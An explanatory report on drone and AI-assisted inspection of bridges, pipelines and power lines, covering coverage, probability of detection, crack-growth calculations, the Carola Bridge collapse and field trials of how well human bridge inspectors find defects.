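# AI inspection of bridges, pipelines and power lines: coverage and finding defects

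## What inspection is for and what machines now do in it

Infrastructure inspection is the regular examination of structures such as bridges, pipelines and power lines to find damage before it causes a collapse, leak or fire. The owner, usually a public agency or utility company, sends its own inspectors or hires a contractor, and a regulator sets how often they must inspect and what they must record. Drones and crawling robots now travel along some of these structures in place of inspectors, and image-recognition software checks some of the images for damage.

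A missed defect can kill many people. In November 2018 a hook broke on a transmission line owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), northern California's main electricity and gas company. The break started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and did about $16 billion of damage. Idaho National Laboratory's *Drones for Maintenance Inspections* (2026) links the failure to inadequate inspection.

### How people inspect bridges, pipelines and power lines

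Most bridges in the United States get a routine inspection about every two years, though some in good condition go longer between inspections. A small team walks the deck, looks at the beams and supports from below or from a lift, and rates the condition of each part. Federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, require at least one qualified team leader at the bridge. The eCFR defines a closer, "hands-on" inspection as one done within arm's length of the individual beam, cable or plate. Inspectors rely mainly on their eyes and sometimes add ultrasound or other tests. If they find a defect that needs immediate action to keep the public safe, they must record a "critical finding", and the owner may have to close the bridge or limit its traffic. Lesser defects go into the maintenance plan.

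Visual inspection by people is still the main method for bridges, according to *Drone-based bridge inspections*, a 2025 research review by Panigati, Zini and colleagues. The review also lists the method's weaknesses: inspectors cannot reach some parts, their judgments vary with experience, and damage that begins soon after one visit may go unseen until the next, years later. Drones mainly help with viewing the parts that are hard to reach. They are now used in all 50 US states, according to *UAS 2.0*, a Federal Highway Administration page.

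Most pipelines are underground, where inspectors cannot see them. In an in-line inspection, a crew loads a tool carrying sensors into the pipe, and the flow of oil or gas pushes it to a receiving station that may be many miles away. Magnetic sensors detect where lost metal disturbs a magnetic field, and ultrasonic sensors time echoes from the pipe wall. Analysts, who often work for the tool's supplier, turn the recording into a list of suspected flaws with their positions and estimated sizes. The pipeline's owner then decides where to dig, examines the bare pipe and repairs it, and may lower the pressure in the meantime. Operators also use other checks. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates PG&E and has appointed an independent safety monitor over the company. CPUC's *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* lists in-line inspection, leak surveys and pipeline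 patrols among the monitor's first concerns.

The older methods of inspecting power lines are patrols on foot or by road, bucket trucks, helicopters and climbing. An inspector who finds a problem writes a tag, the company's record of a condition that needs repair, and marks it with a letter for urgency. At PG&E, an A tag calls for repair within one day and an X tag within seven, while other letters allow longer. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) puts the number of aerial inspections PG&E completed in 2025 at 266,810 for distribution structures, mostly the wooden poles that carry local lines, in districts with a high fire threat. These inspections produced about 25 tags per 100 structures, compared with 9 for the much smaller number of ground inspections in the same districts. The two groups of structures may differ, but PG&E attributes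 part of a recent rise in urgent findings to the new views from the air.

### Three jobs inside "AI inspection"

The term "AI inspection" covers moving the sensor, reading the data and deciding what to report. A company can automate any one of these and leave the others to people.

Moving the sensor is the most automated part of inspection. In-line pipeline tools have never had pilots, but drones usually do. PG&E (2025) reports flying drones to inspect more than 250,000 distribution structures in 2024, and tells customers that a pilot will be standing within sight of any drone they notice. The company has been trying to eliminate the pilot's trip to the site by using docks, which the aviation magazine Vertical describes as combined hangars and charging stations at remote sites. A pilot at PG&E's aviation base in Concord can fly the docked drone by hand or start a pre-programmed mission.

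PG&E's *EPIC 3.41* (2025), the final report on a three-year trial of docked drones, scored flight and image quality separately. In one round, a supplier's drone made six inspection flights, three under manual control and three automated. All six met the standard for safe, stable and connected flight, but every set of images failed PG&E's quality standard, and on one automated patrol reviewers could not see the wire at all. The drone lacked automatic collision avoidance, so it had to stay too far away for its camera to take adequate images. PG&E dropped that supplier and continued with another, whose drone could fly closer, but the company did not score the images in the final round because it already knew that the camera was not good enough.

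Drone operators have since gained broader permission to fly. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Certificate of Waiver* (2026) allows PG&E to fly small drones beyond the pilot's sight and over people and moving vehicles. In Britain, National Grid's *Powering the Future* announces regular use of drones on the high-voltage network of England and Wales, with pilots in a central control room working alongside existing helicopters and line workers. Prototypes also exist in which a sensor on the grid dispatches a drone and software interprets what it records. No US utility had deployed such a system at scale by July 2026, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

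Reading the data is only partly automated. PG&E has tested about 230 image-recognition models from 14 suppliers on its own photographs, and planned final tests for 2026. Filsinger Energy Partners report that the company wants such software to "augment, not replace" its inspectors, for instance by moving the most worrying images to the front of the queue. PG&E already uses a program called Waldo for a narrower task. It searches old inspection photographs for connectors, the fittings that join wires, because the company has no map of where the riskiest types are. Waldo has processed about 300,000 poles and marked about 160,000 locations with high-risk connectors. It identifies the type of connector, but someone still has to determine whether a particular one is failing.

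In these programs, people still decide what to report and what to do about it. In the pole pilot at ComEd, the electricity company for northern Illinois, the software comes close to making that decision. ComEd has more than 1.3 million distribution poles. Its crews traditionally measure a wooden pole around the base and calculate how much strength remains, but rot at the top shows only from above. ComEd's *Driving Innovation* (2026) reports that crews have also photographed pole tops with drones since 2024. Field engineers compared thousands of the images, judging which pole was worse, and ComEd trained a model on their answers. The model gives each pole a health score, and staff use the ranking to choose which poles to replace or reinforce. CBS News' *ComEd's pilot program uses drones, AI to search for damaged power poles* (2026) still described it as a pilot in August.

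ComEd reports that the model is 86 percent accurate, measured against the judgment of human experts. This is evidence that the model can reproduce expert opinion about photographs, but it does not show how many dangerously weak poles the model ranks as healthy, since the experts cannot see inside the wood either. ComEd did cut up six retired poles in its laboratory to study where decay sits and when reinforcement would help. Because the model had picked out all six, examining them could reveal sound poles it had wrongly flagged but not rotten poles it had missed.

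A separate ComEd system searches ordinary drone photographs for parts and damage. *Automating Grid Analytics*, Innovate Energy Now's summary of a 2024 conference talk, gives the system's detection accuracy as 68% to 90% depending on the component, with higher accuracy for common parts such as crossarms than for rarer ones such as lightning arresters. Inspectors correct the output, and ComEd retrains the software on the corrections. ComEd's Joey Martinez told the conference that the company would "always have a human in the loop".

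### Terms for what an inspection finds and misses

*Coverage* is the share of an asset, or of a list of assets, that an inspection scanned or photographed to a stated standard. The standard matters because the six failed image sets at PG&E would count as full coverage if the drone only had to complete its route.

A *miss* is a real defect within the inspection's scope that the inspection did not report. A *false call* is a reported defect that does not exist or does not matter. False calls take up repair crews' and reviewers' time. In 2025, PG&E's review teams reviewed 268,702 distribution tags and cancelled 37,309 of them. For 82% of the cancelled tags, the stated reason was that no condition required a repair. Those tags were false calls in the company's own judgment, but if reviewers wrongly cancel the tag for a real defect, that defect becomes a miss.

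The *probability of detection* (POD) is the chance that an inspection method detects a defect of a given type and size. A method therefore has many PODs, and its POD for large cracks is a poor guide to its POD for small ones. The pipeline industry also uses separate probabilities for identifying a flaw correctly and for reporting it.

Software developers more often use recall and precision. They run the program on a test set of images in which experts have already marked the defects. *Recall* is the share of those defects that the software finds, and *precision* is the share of the software's detections that are real. If a test set contains 100 defects and a program marks 120 places, of which 90 are real defects, its recall is 90% and its precision is 75%. Filsinger Energy Partners report that Waldo's precision was between 79% and 94% on the three riskiest connector types, so up to about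 a fifth of its identifications of a given type were wrong. Precision doesn't measure how many risky connectors Waldo missed, which matters more for preventing fires.

A *proxy objective* is a measurable target that stands in for the real aim. The number of structures photographed is a natural proxy for the number of dangerous defects found, because a manager can count photographs the same day, while a missed defect may stay hidden until something breaks. PG&E's public summary of its 2024 drone work reports the number of structures and missions flown. The number of tags per 100 structures is more informative, but it also leaves out defects that inspectors missed.

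### The chain from scan to repair

An inspection is useful only if it scans the defective part, the defect is visible in the data, a person or program detects it, the report includes it, and the owner repairs it in time. Filsinger Energy Partners documents cases from PG&E's network that illustrate each of these five steps.

Regular drone inspections can miss defects in the spans of wire between transmission towers. In a 2025 pilot, drones photographed 1,550 of these spans closely enough to show single strands of wire. Inspectors wrote 85 tags for conditions that the regular drone inspections had not identified. Seven were A tags, the most urgent kind, and six of those were for mid-span damage. The pilot also located 2,044 splices, where two lengths of wire join, while the regular inspections had recorded 774 on the same spans. PG&E plans to pilot span inspections from 2026 to 2028 in areas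 of extreme wildfire risk, midway through its three-year inspection cycle.

PG&E does not run internal diagnostic tests on overhead transformers, so inspections miss decay inside the casing until it produces an outward sign such as a leak. Better analysis of the photographs would not reveal it sooner.

A fire started in September 2023 after a bird touched a transmission line and current reached a steel pole and a metal fence touching it. Inspectors had already written three tags on that line for a fence standing too close, but they had missed the place where the fence touched the pole.

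Whether an inspector reports a defect depends on written rules as well as on attention. Under PG&E's 2025 instructions, inspectors had to report slack in the wires that brace a pole only if the wires hung more than three feet from taut. After more testing, the company cut the limit to two inches for 2026, so an inspector who could correctly leave out a foot of slack in 2025 would have to report it a year later.

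A defect can go unrepaired even after inspectors have found and reported it. One of the 2025 ignitions that the monitor reviewed involved an improperly built clamp with a repair tag open since 2021. Inspectors had rechecked the clamp in three successive years and found its condition unchanged.

Losses at these steps multiply. Take an invented network with 1,000 real defects:

| Step | Share that passes | Defects remaining |
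|---|---:|---:|
| Scanned | 98% | 980 |
| Visible in the data | 85% | 833 |
| Detected | 90% | 750 |
| Reported | 80% | 600 |

The calculation is 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.60. The owner can truthfully announce 98% coverage even though 400 of the 1,000 defects are missing from the report, only 20 of them because nobody scanned them. Raising coverage to 100% would increase the reported share to 61%, while raising the reporting step from 80% to 90% would increase it to 67%. At the original 60%, an owner who repairs nine in ten of the reported defects in time makes 540 repairs.

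Each percentage in the table applies only to the defects that remain after the previous step. The software detects 90% of the defects visible in the data, which is 75% of all 1,000 defects. A supplier that tests its program on clear, labeled photographs measures only the share of visible defects it detects, and a buyer who mistakes this for the performance of the whole inspection will expect far too much. But a trial that compares the final report with what engineers find when they take the structure apart already includes every earlier loss, so multiplying its result by coverage would count some misses twice.

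The mix of defects matters for the same reason. Small cracks are less likely to show in a photograph, so they make up a smaller share of the visible defects than of all defects on the structure. They are also harder to detect when they do show, so a detection rate belongs in the multiplication only if it was measured on a mix similar to that of the visible defects.

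## Deciding which defects must be found and which sensor can show them

Before choosing a drone, pipeline tool or program, an engineer has to decide how small a defect the inspection must catch. That depends on how large the defect must be to cause failure, how fast it grows and how long it will be until the next inspection. The type of defect limits the choice of sensor, because some of the most dangerous damage never reaches a surface that a camera can photograph.

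### Working back from failure

US regulations for gas transmission pipelines use this reasoning for cracks. In FindLaw's copy of the rule, current to January 2025, a pipeline's remaining life is the time a crack needs to grow large enough to fail at the maximum allowed pressure. The operator must re-evaluate the pipeline before half of that time has passed. The calculation must also account for the inspection tool's detection threshold, probability of detection and sizing errors.

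Take an invented pipeline with a wall 10 mm thick, in which a crack 6 mm deep would fail at maximum pressure. Cracks deepen by 0.4 mm a year, and the operator inspects every five years. A crack therefore grows 2 mm between inspections, and any crack already deeper than 4 mm will fail before the next one. A tool that reliably catches 4 mm cracks is just good enough, but it gives the operator only one chance to find each crack. If the engineer wants two chances, the tool must catch cracks of 2 mm:

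smallest size to catch = failure size − (growth per year × years between inspections × number of chances)

= 6 − (0.4 × 5 × 2) = 2 mm

The inspection interval matters as much as the tool. *Pipeline Safety* (2026), a proposed rule from PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator, gives the longest permitted intervals in high-consequence areas as five years for hazardous liquid pipelines and seven for gas pipelines. At seven years, the two-chance requirement in the example falls from 2 mm to 0.4 mm.

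The tool's sizing error affects what the analyst must report. According to PHMSA, which relies partly on suppliers' and operators' figures, current tools can size cracks in the body of a pipe to within 1 mm with 90% certainty. A 2 mm crack may therefore measure 1 mm in the data. An analyst who leaves out everything measuring less than 2 mm will omit some of the cracks the inspection was meant to catch.

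The growth rate is usually an estimate, and the requirement is very sensitive to it:

| Growth per year | Growth in five years | Deepest crack that can wait for the next inspection | Time for a 2 mm crack to fail |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 mm | 2 mm | 4 mm | 10 years |
| 0.8 mm | 4 mm | 2 mm | 5 years |
| 1.2 mm | 6 mm | 0 mm | 3.3 years |

At three times the assumed rate, a crack that starts the day after one inspection can break the pipe by the next. A better sensor cannot solve this, so the operator has to inspect more often, lower the pressure or stop whatever is making the cracks grow. With the same 2 mm tool, the operator would have to inspect every 20 months to restore two chances to find each crack. At five-year intervals, about a third of cracks will grow from 2 mm to failure between inspections.

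A threefold error in growth rate is easy to make with fatigue cracks, which grow a little each time the load rises and falls. The rule lists the Paris law as one way to calculate this growth. The law gives growth per cycle as C × (ΔK)^m, where C and m are constants for the material and ΔK measures the swing in stress at the crack's tip. ΔK is proportional to the swing in load and roughly to the square root of the crack's depth. For steel, m is often about 3, so if pressure swings are 44% larger than assumed, the crack grows three times as fast (1.44³ ≈ 3). Doubling the crack's depth has almost the same effect (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8). The steady growth in the example is therefore a simplification, and a rate measured on small cracks will be too low for large ones.

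The failure size is also uncertain because it depends on the steel's toughness (its resistance to tearing from an existing crack), and operators do not always have records of it. One option under the rule is to assume a toughness of 13 foot-pounds for cracks in the pipe body and 4 for certain seam defects. If cracks have already caused reportable incidents on that pipeline, these figures drop to 5 and 1. At lower toughness, a smaller crack can break the pipe, so the inspection has to find smaller cracks.

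Engineers also have to decide what counts as failure. PHMSA proposes to judge most corrosion on liquid pipelines by the pressure at which the weakened pipe would burst. It would keep a separate depth limit of half the wall's thickness for localized pits, because a narrow pit can leak even when the pipe around it is strong enough not to burst.

A stricter requirement also costs money. Colonial Pipeline told the regulator that more than half of the 251 dents it had dug up over a decade under the existing criteria probably posed no threat. Operators therefore have reason to ask for looser criteria, but these are safe only if the tools measure dents well enough to support the calculation.

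### Why a second inspection may find little more

If one inspection finds 90% of defects, a second with the same probability of detection reduces the share missed from 10% to 1% only if the misses are independent, meaning that a defect missed the first time is no harder than any other to find the second time. *Repeated Inspections*, a web article on inspection statistics, explains that multiplying the miss rates without this condition is a common mistake.

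Defects that one inspection misses are usually harder than average for the same sensor to find on a second inspection. Suppose a structure has 1,000 defects, 80 of them in a part where the sensor cannot register them. The first inspection finds 900 of the other 920, which gives it a probability of detection (POD) of 90%. The second finds nearly all of the 20 that the first missed by chance, but none of the 80. Together the two inspections miss about 8% of the defects, not the 1% expected if their misses were independent, and further inspections with the same sensor would still miss those 80.

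Repeated inspections can also miss the same defect even when the sensor is able to show it. A drone that flies the same route each year photographs a bracket from the same side, and the same program tends to make similar mistakes on similar images. People can repeat their mistakes too. In *Analysis of Reliability and Effectiveness of Repeated Inspections*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied simulated cracks in a titanium plate, using a probe that induces electric currents in the metal. They warn that an inspector's earlier results can influence later readings, so the readings may not be independent.

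The second inspection in the example recovered the 20 chance misses, so *Repeated Inspections* goes too far in denying that repetition improves detection at all. Jung and colleagues recommend repeated inspections, as long as the analysis accounts for the correlation. Defect growth also helps, because a crack that was 2 mm deep at one inspection may be 4 mm deep at the next. But if the sensor cannot register a defect at any size, the operator needs a different sensor.

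### Which defects a camera can show

The table lists defects that cause failures in each type of asset and whether an ordinary camera can show them, assuming the camera photographs every accessible surface.

| Asset | Defect | Can a camera show it? | What else can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Fatigue crack in steel | Yes, once it reaches an exposed surface | Ultrasound |
| Bridge | Corroded or cracked tendon inside concrete | No, though the concrete may crack later | Magnetic measurement, acoustic monitoring, opening the concrete |
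| Pipeline | Stress corrosion crack | No, on a buried pipe | Ultrasonic crack tools |
| Pipeline | Seam crack | No, on a buried pipe | Ultrasonic crack tools |
| Power line | Worn hook | Yes, from the right angle | Removing and measuring the hook |
| Power line | Failing connector | Only if there is outward damage | Infrared camera |
| Power line | Decay inside a wooden pole | No | Striking or drilling the pole |

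A defect that a camera can normally show may still be hidden. Paint, rust or dirt can cover a fatigue crack in a steel beam, and a crack that starts inside a weld is invisible until it reaches the surface. A hook wears where it rubs against the plate that supports it, and the plate may hide the worn surface. The camera has to view the hook from a side where the lost metal changes the hook's outline, with enough detail to measure the change.

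A connector can overheat before it looks damaged. An infrared camera can show the heat, but only while the line is carrying enough current, so a flight when demand is low could photograph every connector and still miss the defective ones.

In pipelines, stress corrosion cracks form where a corrosive environment acts on steel under tension, while seam cracks follow the weld that runs along the length of a pipe. Both can be deep but very narrow. They remove little metal, so a magnetic tool designed to measure corrosion may not detect them. Ultrasonic tools are better suited to cracks, but conventional ones need liquid to carry the sound into the steel. Electromagnetic acoustic transducer (EMAT) tools generate the sound in the steel itself, so they also work in gas pipelines.

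These tools have improved. PHMSA cites a 2004 study that found in-line tools unreliable for defects in lengthwise seams. The agency now considers magnetic and EMAT tools, used together, able to assess corrosion that preferentially attacks the seam, which older tools could not detect reliably. Colonial told the regulator that the probability of detection had risen from 80% in 2000 to 90%, helped by many more sensors on each tool. That still leaves one defect in ten undetected, and the figure is not tied to any particular crack size.

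The best test for a wooden pole is to strike it with a hammer. A federal workplace safety rule, quoted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, tells workers to use one weighing about three pounds. Sound wood gives a clear note and a sharp rebound, while a pocket of decay gives a dull sound or a weaker rebound. Southern pine poles can rot inside if the preservative did not penetrate well enough, according to the USDA Rural Utilities Service's *RUS Bulletin 1730B-121*, so an intact surface does not prove the wood is sound.

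The hammer test covers only about the bottom six feet. ComEd's drones photograph the tops of poles, so the two methods together would still leave the inside of most of the pole unchecked. Decay near the ground is especially dangerous because the whole pole can fall. AEGIS, an insurer of utilities, describes a pole that snapped at its base and started a fire that burned a million acres and killed two people. A contractor had inspected the pole earlier that year, rejected it and attached a red tag.

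### The Carola Bridge

Part of the Carola Bridge in Dresden, Germany, collapsed into the Elbe at 2:58 a.m. on September 11, 2024. The section that fell carried trams, pedestrians and cyclists, but it was empty at the time and the collapse injured nobody. The engineering firm MKP, the city's experts, published a summary of its findings in May 2025. MKP's *Gutachten zur Ursache des Teileinsturzes* (2025) gives stress corrosion cracking in the tendons as the single cause. Tendons are the bundles of high-strength steel wire that hold the concrete in compression.

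The damage probably began during construction. *Die wechselvolle Geschichte der Carolabrücke in Dresden* (Scheerer et al.) explains that builders left some tendons in their ducts for a long time before filling the ducts with mortar. Moisture probably condensed on the steel, and the resulting corrosion released hydrogen, which made the wires crack. The mortar later stopped the corrosion, but decades of traffic extended the cracks until wires broke. Where the bridge failed, more than two-thirds of the tendons in the deck had at most 20% of their steel intact.

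Inspectors had recorded fine cracks across the deck in 2000. Engineers attributed them to creep, the slow deformation of concrete under load, because they already knew the bridge was sagging. This explanation was plausible, but they did not consider that tendon wires might be breaking. The cracks were less than 0.2 mm wide, below the limit in the standards, and *Carolabrücke in Dresden* (Marx, 2025) reports that they did not change noticeably over time.

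The engineers knew that this type of steel was vulnerable. They had calculated in 1996 that the bridge would give visible warning before it failed, so they expected larger cracks if the tendons were badly damaged. But the cracks stayed small because the deck contained so much steel that it stretched very little as individual wires broke, and because a cross-connection transferred load to the neighboring section. MKP concludes that the investigations followed the regulations and that the usual methods could not have found the damage.

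The engineers needed to know how many wires were still intact. A drone with perfect coverage would have photographed cracks that the inspectors had already recorded, and a sharper image would only have allowed a more precise measurement of the cracks' width.

Scheerer et al. also describe what was possibly a better clue on the surface, cracks running parallel to the tendons. Inspectors had known about some of these cracks but never investigated them. Their cause was still uncertain when the paper appeared, but similar cracks had indicated serious tendon damage on other bridges. At the Elsenbrücke in Berlin, breaking wires helped to open a crack up to 1.8 mm wide, according to DGZfP (2022), the German society for nondestructive testing, and the authorities immediately closed that part of the bridge. Photographs can therefore give a reason to investigate hidden tendons, but photographs that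 show no damage are weak evidence that the tendons are sound.

Other sensors can detect the damage more directly, but each misses some defects. After the collapse, specialists magnetized parts of the remaining structure and looked for distortions in the magnetic field caused by broken wires. Engineers opened three places where the measurements indicated possible breaks and found broken wires at two, including a tendon with nine of its 24 wires broken. They also found broken wires where the measurements had indicated none. Even with the asphalt removed, the method can detect breaks only when at least 20% of the wires are broken at the same cross-section, and breaks are often spread along a tendon.

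Acoustic monitoring uses sensors on the concrete to detect the sound of a wire breaking. It recorded new breaks in the two remaining sections in early 2025, and Ritter, Zeidler and colleagues (2026) describe its use there until the sections' future is decided. The sensors detect only new breaks, so engineers who install them on an old bridge still don't know how many wires had already broken.

### Transformers on power lines

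The same problem affects PG&E's pole-mounted transformers, which get no internal tests. In substations, the company can run electrical tests on transformers and check their oil for dissolved gases, which can reveal an internal fault. Filsinger Energy Partners report that PG&E supplements external inspections of pole-mounted transformers only with some analysis of their age and of load data from customers' meters.

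Leaking or broken transformers made up 34% of the A tags from PG&E's aerial inspections in 2025. The drone inspections found dangerous equipment, but often only once it needed repair within a day.

Greater coverage also helps less when a defect appears only shortly before failure. Suppose a transformer starts to leak one month before it fails, and inspections take place every three years. Even if each inspection covers every transformer and detects every leak, it will catch only about one in 36 failing transformers before they fail. Inspecting twice as often would raise this to one in 18. An internal test that gave a year's warning would raise it to one in three, even if it were done only every three years, without any extra visits.

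Some transformer defects are visible from outside much earlier. A shipping lock left on a working transformer disables its internal fault device and prevents it from venting. PG&E's 2025 instructions did not require inspectors to write a tag for this defect. The 2026 instructions require an X tag, which means repair within seven days.

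## How well human inspectors find defects

Owners and regulators usually judge a drone or an image-reading program against a human inspector, so they need to know how much a human inspector misses. Federal standards for bridge inspection date from 1971, but the first comprehensive test of the inspectors came 30 years later. *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (Moore, Phares and colleagues, 2001), a Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) report, describes that test. The researchers watched 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carry out ten tasks on seven bridges: six routine inspections, two close inspections of steelwork, and two tasks in which the inspectors worked in teams and followed their own states' procedures.

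### Ratings of overall condition

In a routine inspection, the inspector rates the deck, the beams that carry it and the supports below, each on a scale from 0 to 9. According to the FHWA report's foreword, the federal government uses these ratings to track the condition of the nation's bridges and to divide money among the states.

The inspectors gave each part of a bridge between four and five different ratings on average. From this spread, Moore and colleagues predicted that 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. If a deck's average rating is 5, a single inspector could therefore plausibly rate it anywhere from 3 to 7.

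The inspectors disagreed so much that at least 48% of their ratings must have been wrong, whatever the true condition of the bridges. Compared with the researchers' reference ratings, 58% were wrong. Inspectors also avoided the ends of the scale, rating good parts too low and poor parts too high, so many ratings fell between 5 and 7. Rating poor parts too high is more dangerous because it makes a badly deteriorated bridge look average.

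Inspectors' ratings correlated only weakly with experience and an engineering license, and more strongly with eyesight, formal training, the amount of light and reported fear of traffic.

### Cracks and loose bolts

The first close inspection took place on a retired steel bridge. The researchers planted a crack-like flaw at a small weld and removed the head of one rivet. They gave each inspector a lift, a set of tools and three hours, but the average inspector finished in 75 minutes. Moore and colleagues then compared the inspectors' notes with the known defects:

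| Defect | Inspectors who noted it, out of 42 |
|---|---:|
| Failing paint | 42 |
| General corrosion | 41 |
| Bearings in an abnormal position | 21 |
| Severely corroded rivet heads | 19 |
| Impact damage | 7 |
| Planted weld flaw | 3 |
| Missing rivet head | 2 |

Nearly all the inspectors noted the failing paint and general corrosion, which were spread across the whole bridge. About half noted the bearings, and slightly fewer noted the corroded rivet heads. Very few noted the planted weld flaw or the missing rivet head, which were both small and confined to one spot each.

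In the second close inspection, 44 inspectors examined part of a highway bridge with 174 weld areas. Seven of these areas had marks that looked like cracks, 5 to 30 mm long. Out of 304 chances to report a mark, the inspectors reported 12 (3.9%). Seven inspectors made all 12 reports, and the group also made 43 false calls on other welds.

The 3.9% is not a probability of detection for cracks, because the seven marks were probably not cracks. After the trial, the researchers tested them with dye and magnetic particles, which reveal cracks at or near the surface, and found no sign of a crack in any of them. An inspector who noticed a mark and correctly dismissed it would have counted as missing it. The researchers still considered the marks worth recording, since an inspector cannot rule out a crack by eye.

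The loose bolts on the same bridge are better evidence because they were clearly defects. Three bolts had nuts at least 4 mm away from the plate they should have been tight against. Inspectors had 128 chances to report one of these bolts and did so 31 times (24%).

Some inspectors missed defects because they did not look at every part. Only 56% examined more than three-quarters of the welds around the plates that attach the bracing to the beams. The researchers scored each inspector's coverage of the welds from 0 to 10. Inspectors who scored 8 or more made 11 of the 12 correct reports, and those who scored 4 or less made none. But even the high scorers reported only 8% of the marks, so incomplete coverage only partly explains the missed defects.

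The seven inspectors who found a mark worked closer to the welds than the group as a whole, from about 0.33 m. Inspectors overall believed they were working about 0.63 m away on average, but the observers put the figure at 1.17 m, an average raised by one inspector who refused the lift and used binoculars. The seven also changed their viewing angle more often. Six of them used a flashlight, compared with 59% of the whole group, and six had said beforehand that they expected fatigue cracks on such a bridge, compared with 57% overall.

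Only seven inspectors were successful, so these comparisons are suggestive at best. Inspectors who found several defects took longer than average, perhaps because slow work reveals more defects, because each discovery prompts a closer look, or both. More years in the job did not seem to help. The inspectors who reported no defects on this bridge had more than 14 years' experience on average, compared with about 10 for the whole group.

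### Listening for damage in a concrete deck

Delamination is a split inside a concrete deck, roughly parallel to the surface. Inspectors find it by dragging a chain across the deck or tapping it with a hammer and listening for a change in tone. Moore and colleagues asked teams to map the delamination on two spans of a bridge whose deck showed very few visible signs of damage. In their own survey, which took about two working days, the researchers estimated the delaminated share at 19%. They drilled ten cores from the bridge to check their map, which was correct at every point.

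The 22 survey teams produced figures from 2% to 35%, and only five came within five percentage points of 19%. The trial's rules made the task harder than usual. Many inspectors normally mark the deck as they go, but the teams were not allowed to, and they had to draw their maps on unlined paper. Seven teams had little or no experience of this kind of survey.

A team could report a total close to 19% without having found the right places. Teams that traced the outline of each delamination reported 9% on average, while teams that drew rectangles reported 17%. The rectangles came closer to 19% because they included sound concrete, which offset the delaminations the teams had missed. A repair crew working from those maps would break out sound concrete and leave some of the damage in place.

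Twenty teams supplied maps. Together they marked 69% of the deck as delaminated, but no spot appeared on all 20 maps. Combining the maps removed many of the individual errors. The areas marked by at least five teams covered 21% of the deck and matched the researchers' map fairly well. However, five is the cutoff that comes closest to the known answer. A cutoff of three teams would have given 40% and eight about 6%, and an owner without a reference survey would not know which to choose. Agreement among teams was also sometimes wrong. A core from one spot that at least five teams had marked showed sound concrete.

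### The Purdue trial of crack detection

In *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019) measured how detection depends on crack size, which the FHWA study could not show. At Purdue University in Indiana, they hung pieces of steel beam from a frame 25 feet above the ground to imitate a highway bridge, with a wooden deck for shade and wooden braces to obstruct the inspectors. The painted pieces contained 70 cracks between half an inch and 5⅜ inches long. The researchers grew the cracks at welds by loading the steel repeatedly, and cut those at rivet holes with an electrically charged wire.

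Thirty working inspectors examined painted steel from a lift, taking just over four hours on average. They found an average of 46 of the 70 cracks, or 65%. The best inspector found 60 and the worst found 22. Based on the fitted curve, an inspector has a 50% chance of detecting a crack 1 inch long and a 90% chance of detecting one 5½ inches long.

The 90% length is uncertain because it is slightly longer than the longest crack in the trial, and because the inspectors' results varied too much for the researchers to calculate the usual 95% confidence limit. Three inspectors were no better at finding longer cracks than shorter ones. Excluding them lowers the 90% length to 4½ inches, but an owner would have to test inspectors first to know which ones to exclude.

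The 50% figure probably overstates how well inspectors find short weld cracks. Of the 24 cracks shorter than 1½ inches, 17 were the wire-cut cracks at rivet holes. Inspectors were about 16 percentage points more likely to find these than other types of crack of the same length, about the same difference as an extra inch of length made.

The location of a crack could matter far more than its length. In the trial, 23 of the 30 inspectors found the shortest crack, a half-inch one at a rivet hole, but none found a 3¼-inch crack at the edge of a weld on a reinforcing plate. If each inspector had even a 10% chance of finding the longer crack, all 30 would miss it only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). A second or third inspector would therefore probably not have helped, which is the same problem that arises with repeated sensor inspections.

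The inspectors made an average of 90 false calls each, about two for every crack they found, with a range of 14 to 268. Campbell and colleagues counted a report of a "possible" crack as a false call if there was no crack there, because an owner would have to pay for someone to check it. Inspectors who made more false calls did not find more cracks, so the best results did not come simply from reporting everything suspicious.

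Inspectors also made large errors in measuring the cracks they found. They overestimated the length of cracks at the ends of reinforcing plates by about half an inch on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 inches. An owner comparing two inspectors' reports could easily mistake measurement error for crack growth, or miss real growth.

Experience again had a slight negative association with detection. One likely reason is that inspectors get little practice. Most of those in the trial had seen very few real fatigue cracks, and an inspector who misses a crack on a real bridge may never find out. Campbell and colleagues recommend a standard set of tools, regular feedback and a practical test that inspectors must pass. They suggest that the pass mark could depend on the type of crack, since a 1-inch crack in a critical weld can be more dangerous than a 3-inch crack elsewhere.

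Two other parts of the trial went so badly that the researchers stopped them after 11 inspectors. Looking up from the ground, as in many routine inspections, the inspectors found 4% of the cracks, although the beams completely hid some of them. From the lift, they found 11% of the cracks in unpainted weathering steel, which forms a protective layer of rust. Rust had gradually covered those cracks, whereas traffic on a real bridge would keep opening and closing them, exposing fresh metal.

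At Purdue, inspectors found 46% of painted cracks between half an inch and 1 inch long. Inspectors in the FHWA trial reported about 4% of marks of roughly similar length. The Purdue cracks were real openings in the steel, and the Purdue researchers asked only for cracks, while the FHWA researchers asked for any defects. On an ordinary bridge, an inspector has many other things to check and may not expect a crack, so 65% is probably optimistic for everyday work.

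### Why a good rating does not mean a good search

A condition rating describes the general state of a large part of a bridge. Rust along a whole beam lowers the rating, but a 1-inch crack in otherwise sound steel may leave it unchanged, even if the crack eventually breaks the beam. So two inspectors can agree on a rating of 7 even though both missed the crack.

Moore and colleagues found no strong relationship between how accurate inspectors' ratings were and how many local defects they found. Two of the 14 most accurate raters, or 14%, reported a weld mark, compared with 16% of all inspectors. The inspectors with the most consistent ratings found slightly fewer local defects than average. The groups are small, but these results give an owner no reason to assume that a reliable rater is also good at finding cracks.

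Agreement on individual welds can be just as misleading, because most welds have no defects. In the FHWA weld task, the inspectors should have made 7,538 checks of weld areas, and only 304 of these involved a mark. If every sound weld that an inspector left out of the notes counts as a correct answer, the inspectors were right 95.6% of the time, slightly less than the 96.0% they would have scored by reporting nothing.

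### What happens when inspectors' reports become the answer key

Developers often use inspectors' findings to train and test image-reading software. If inspectors miss a crack, the software learns to treat it as sound steel, and the test counts a correct report of the crack as an error.

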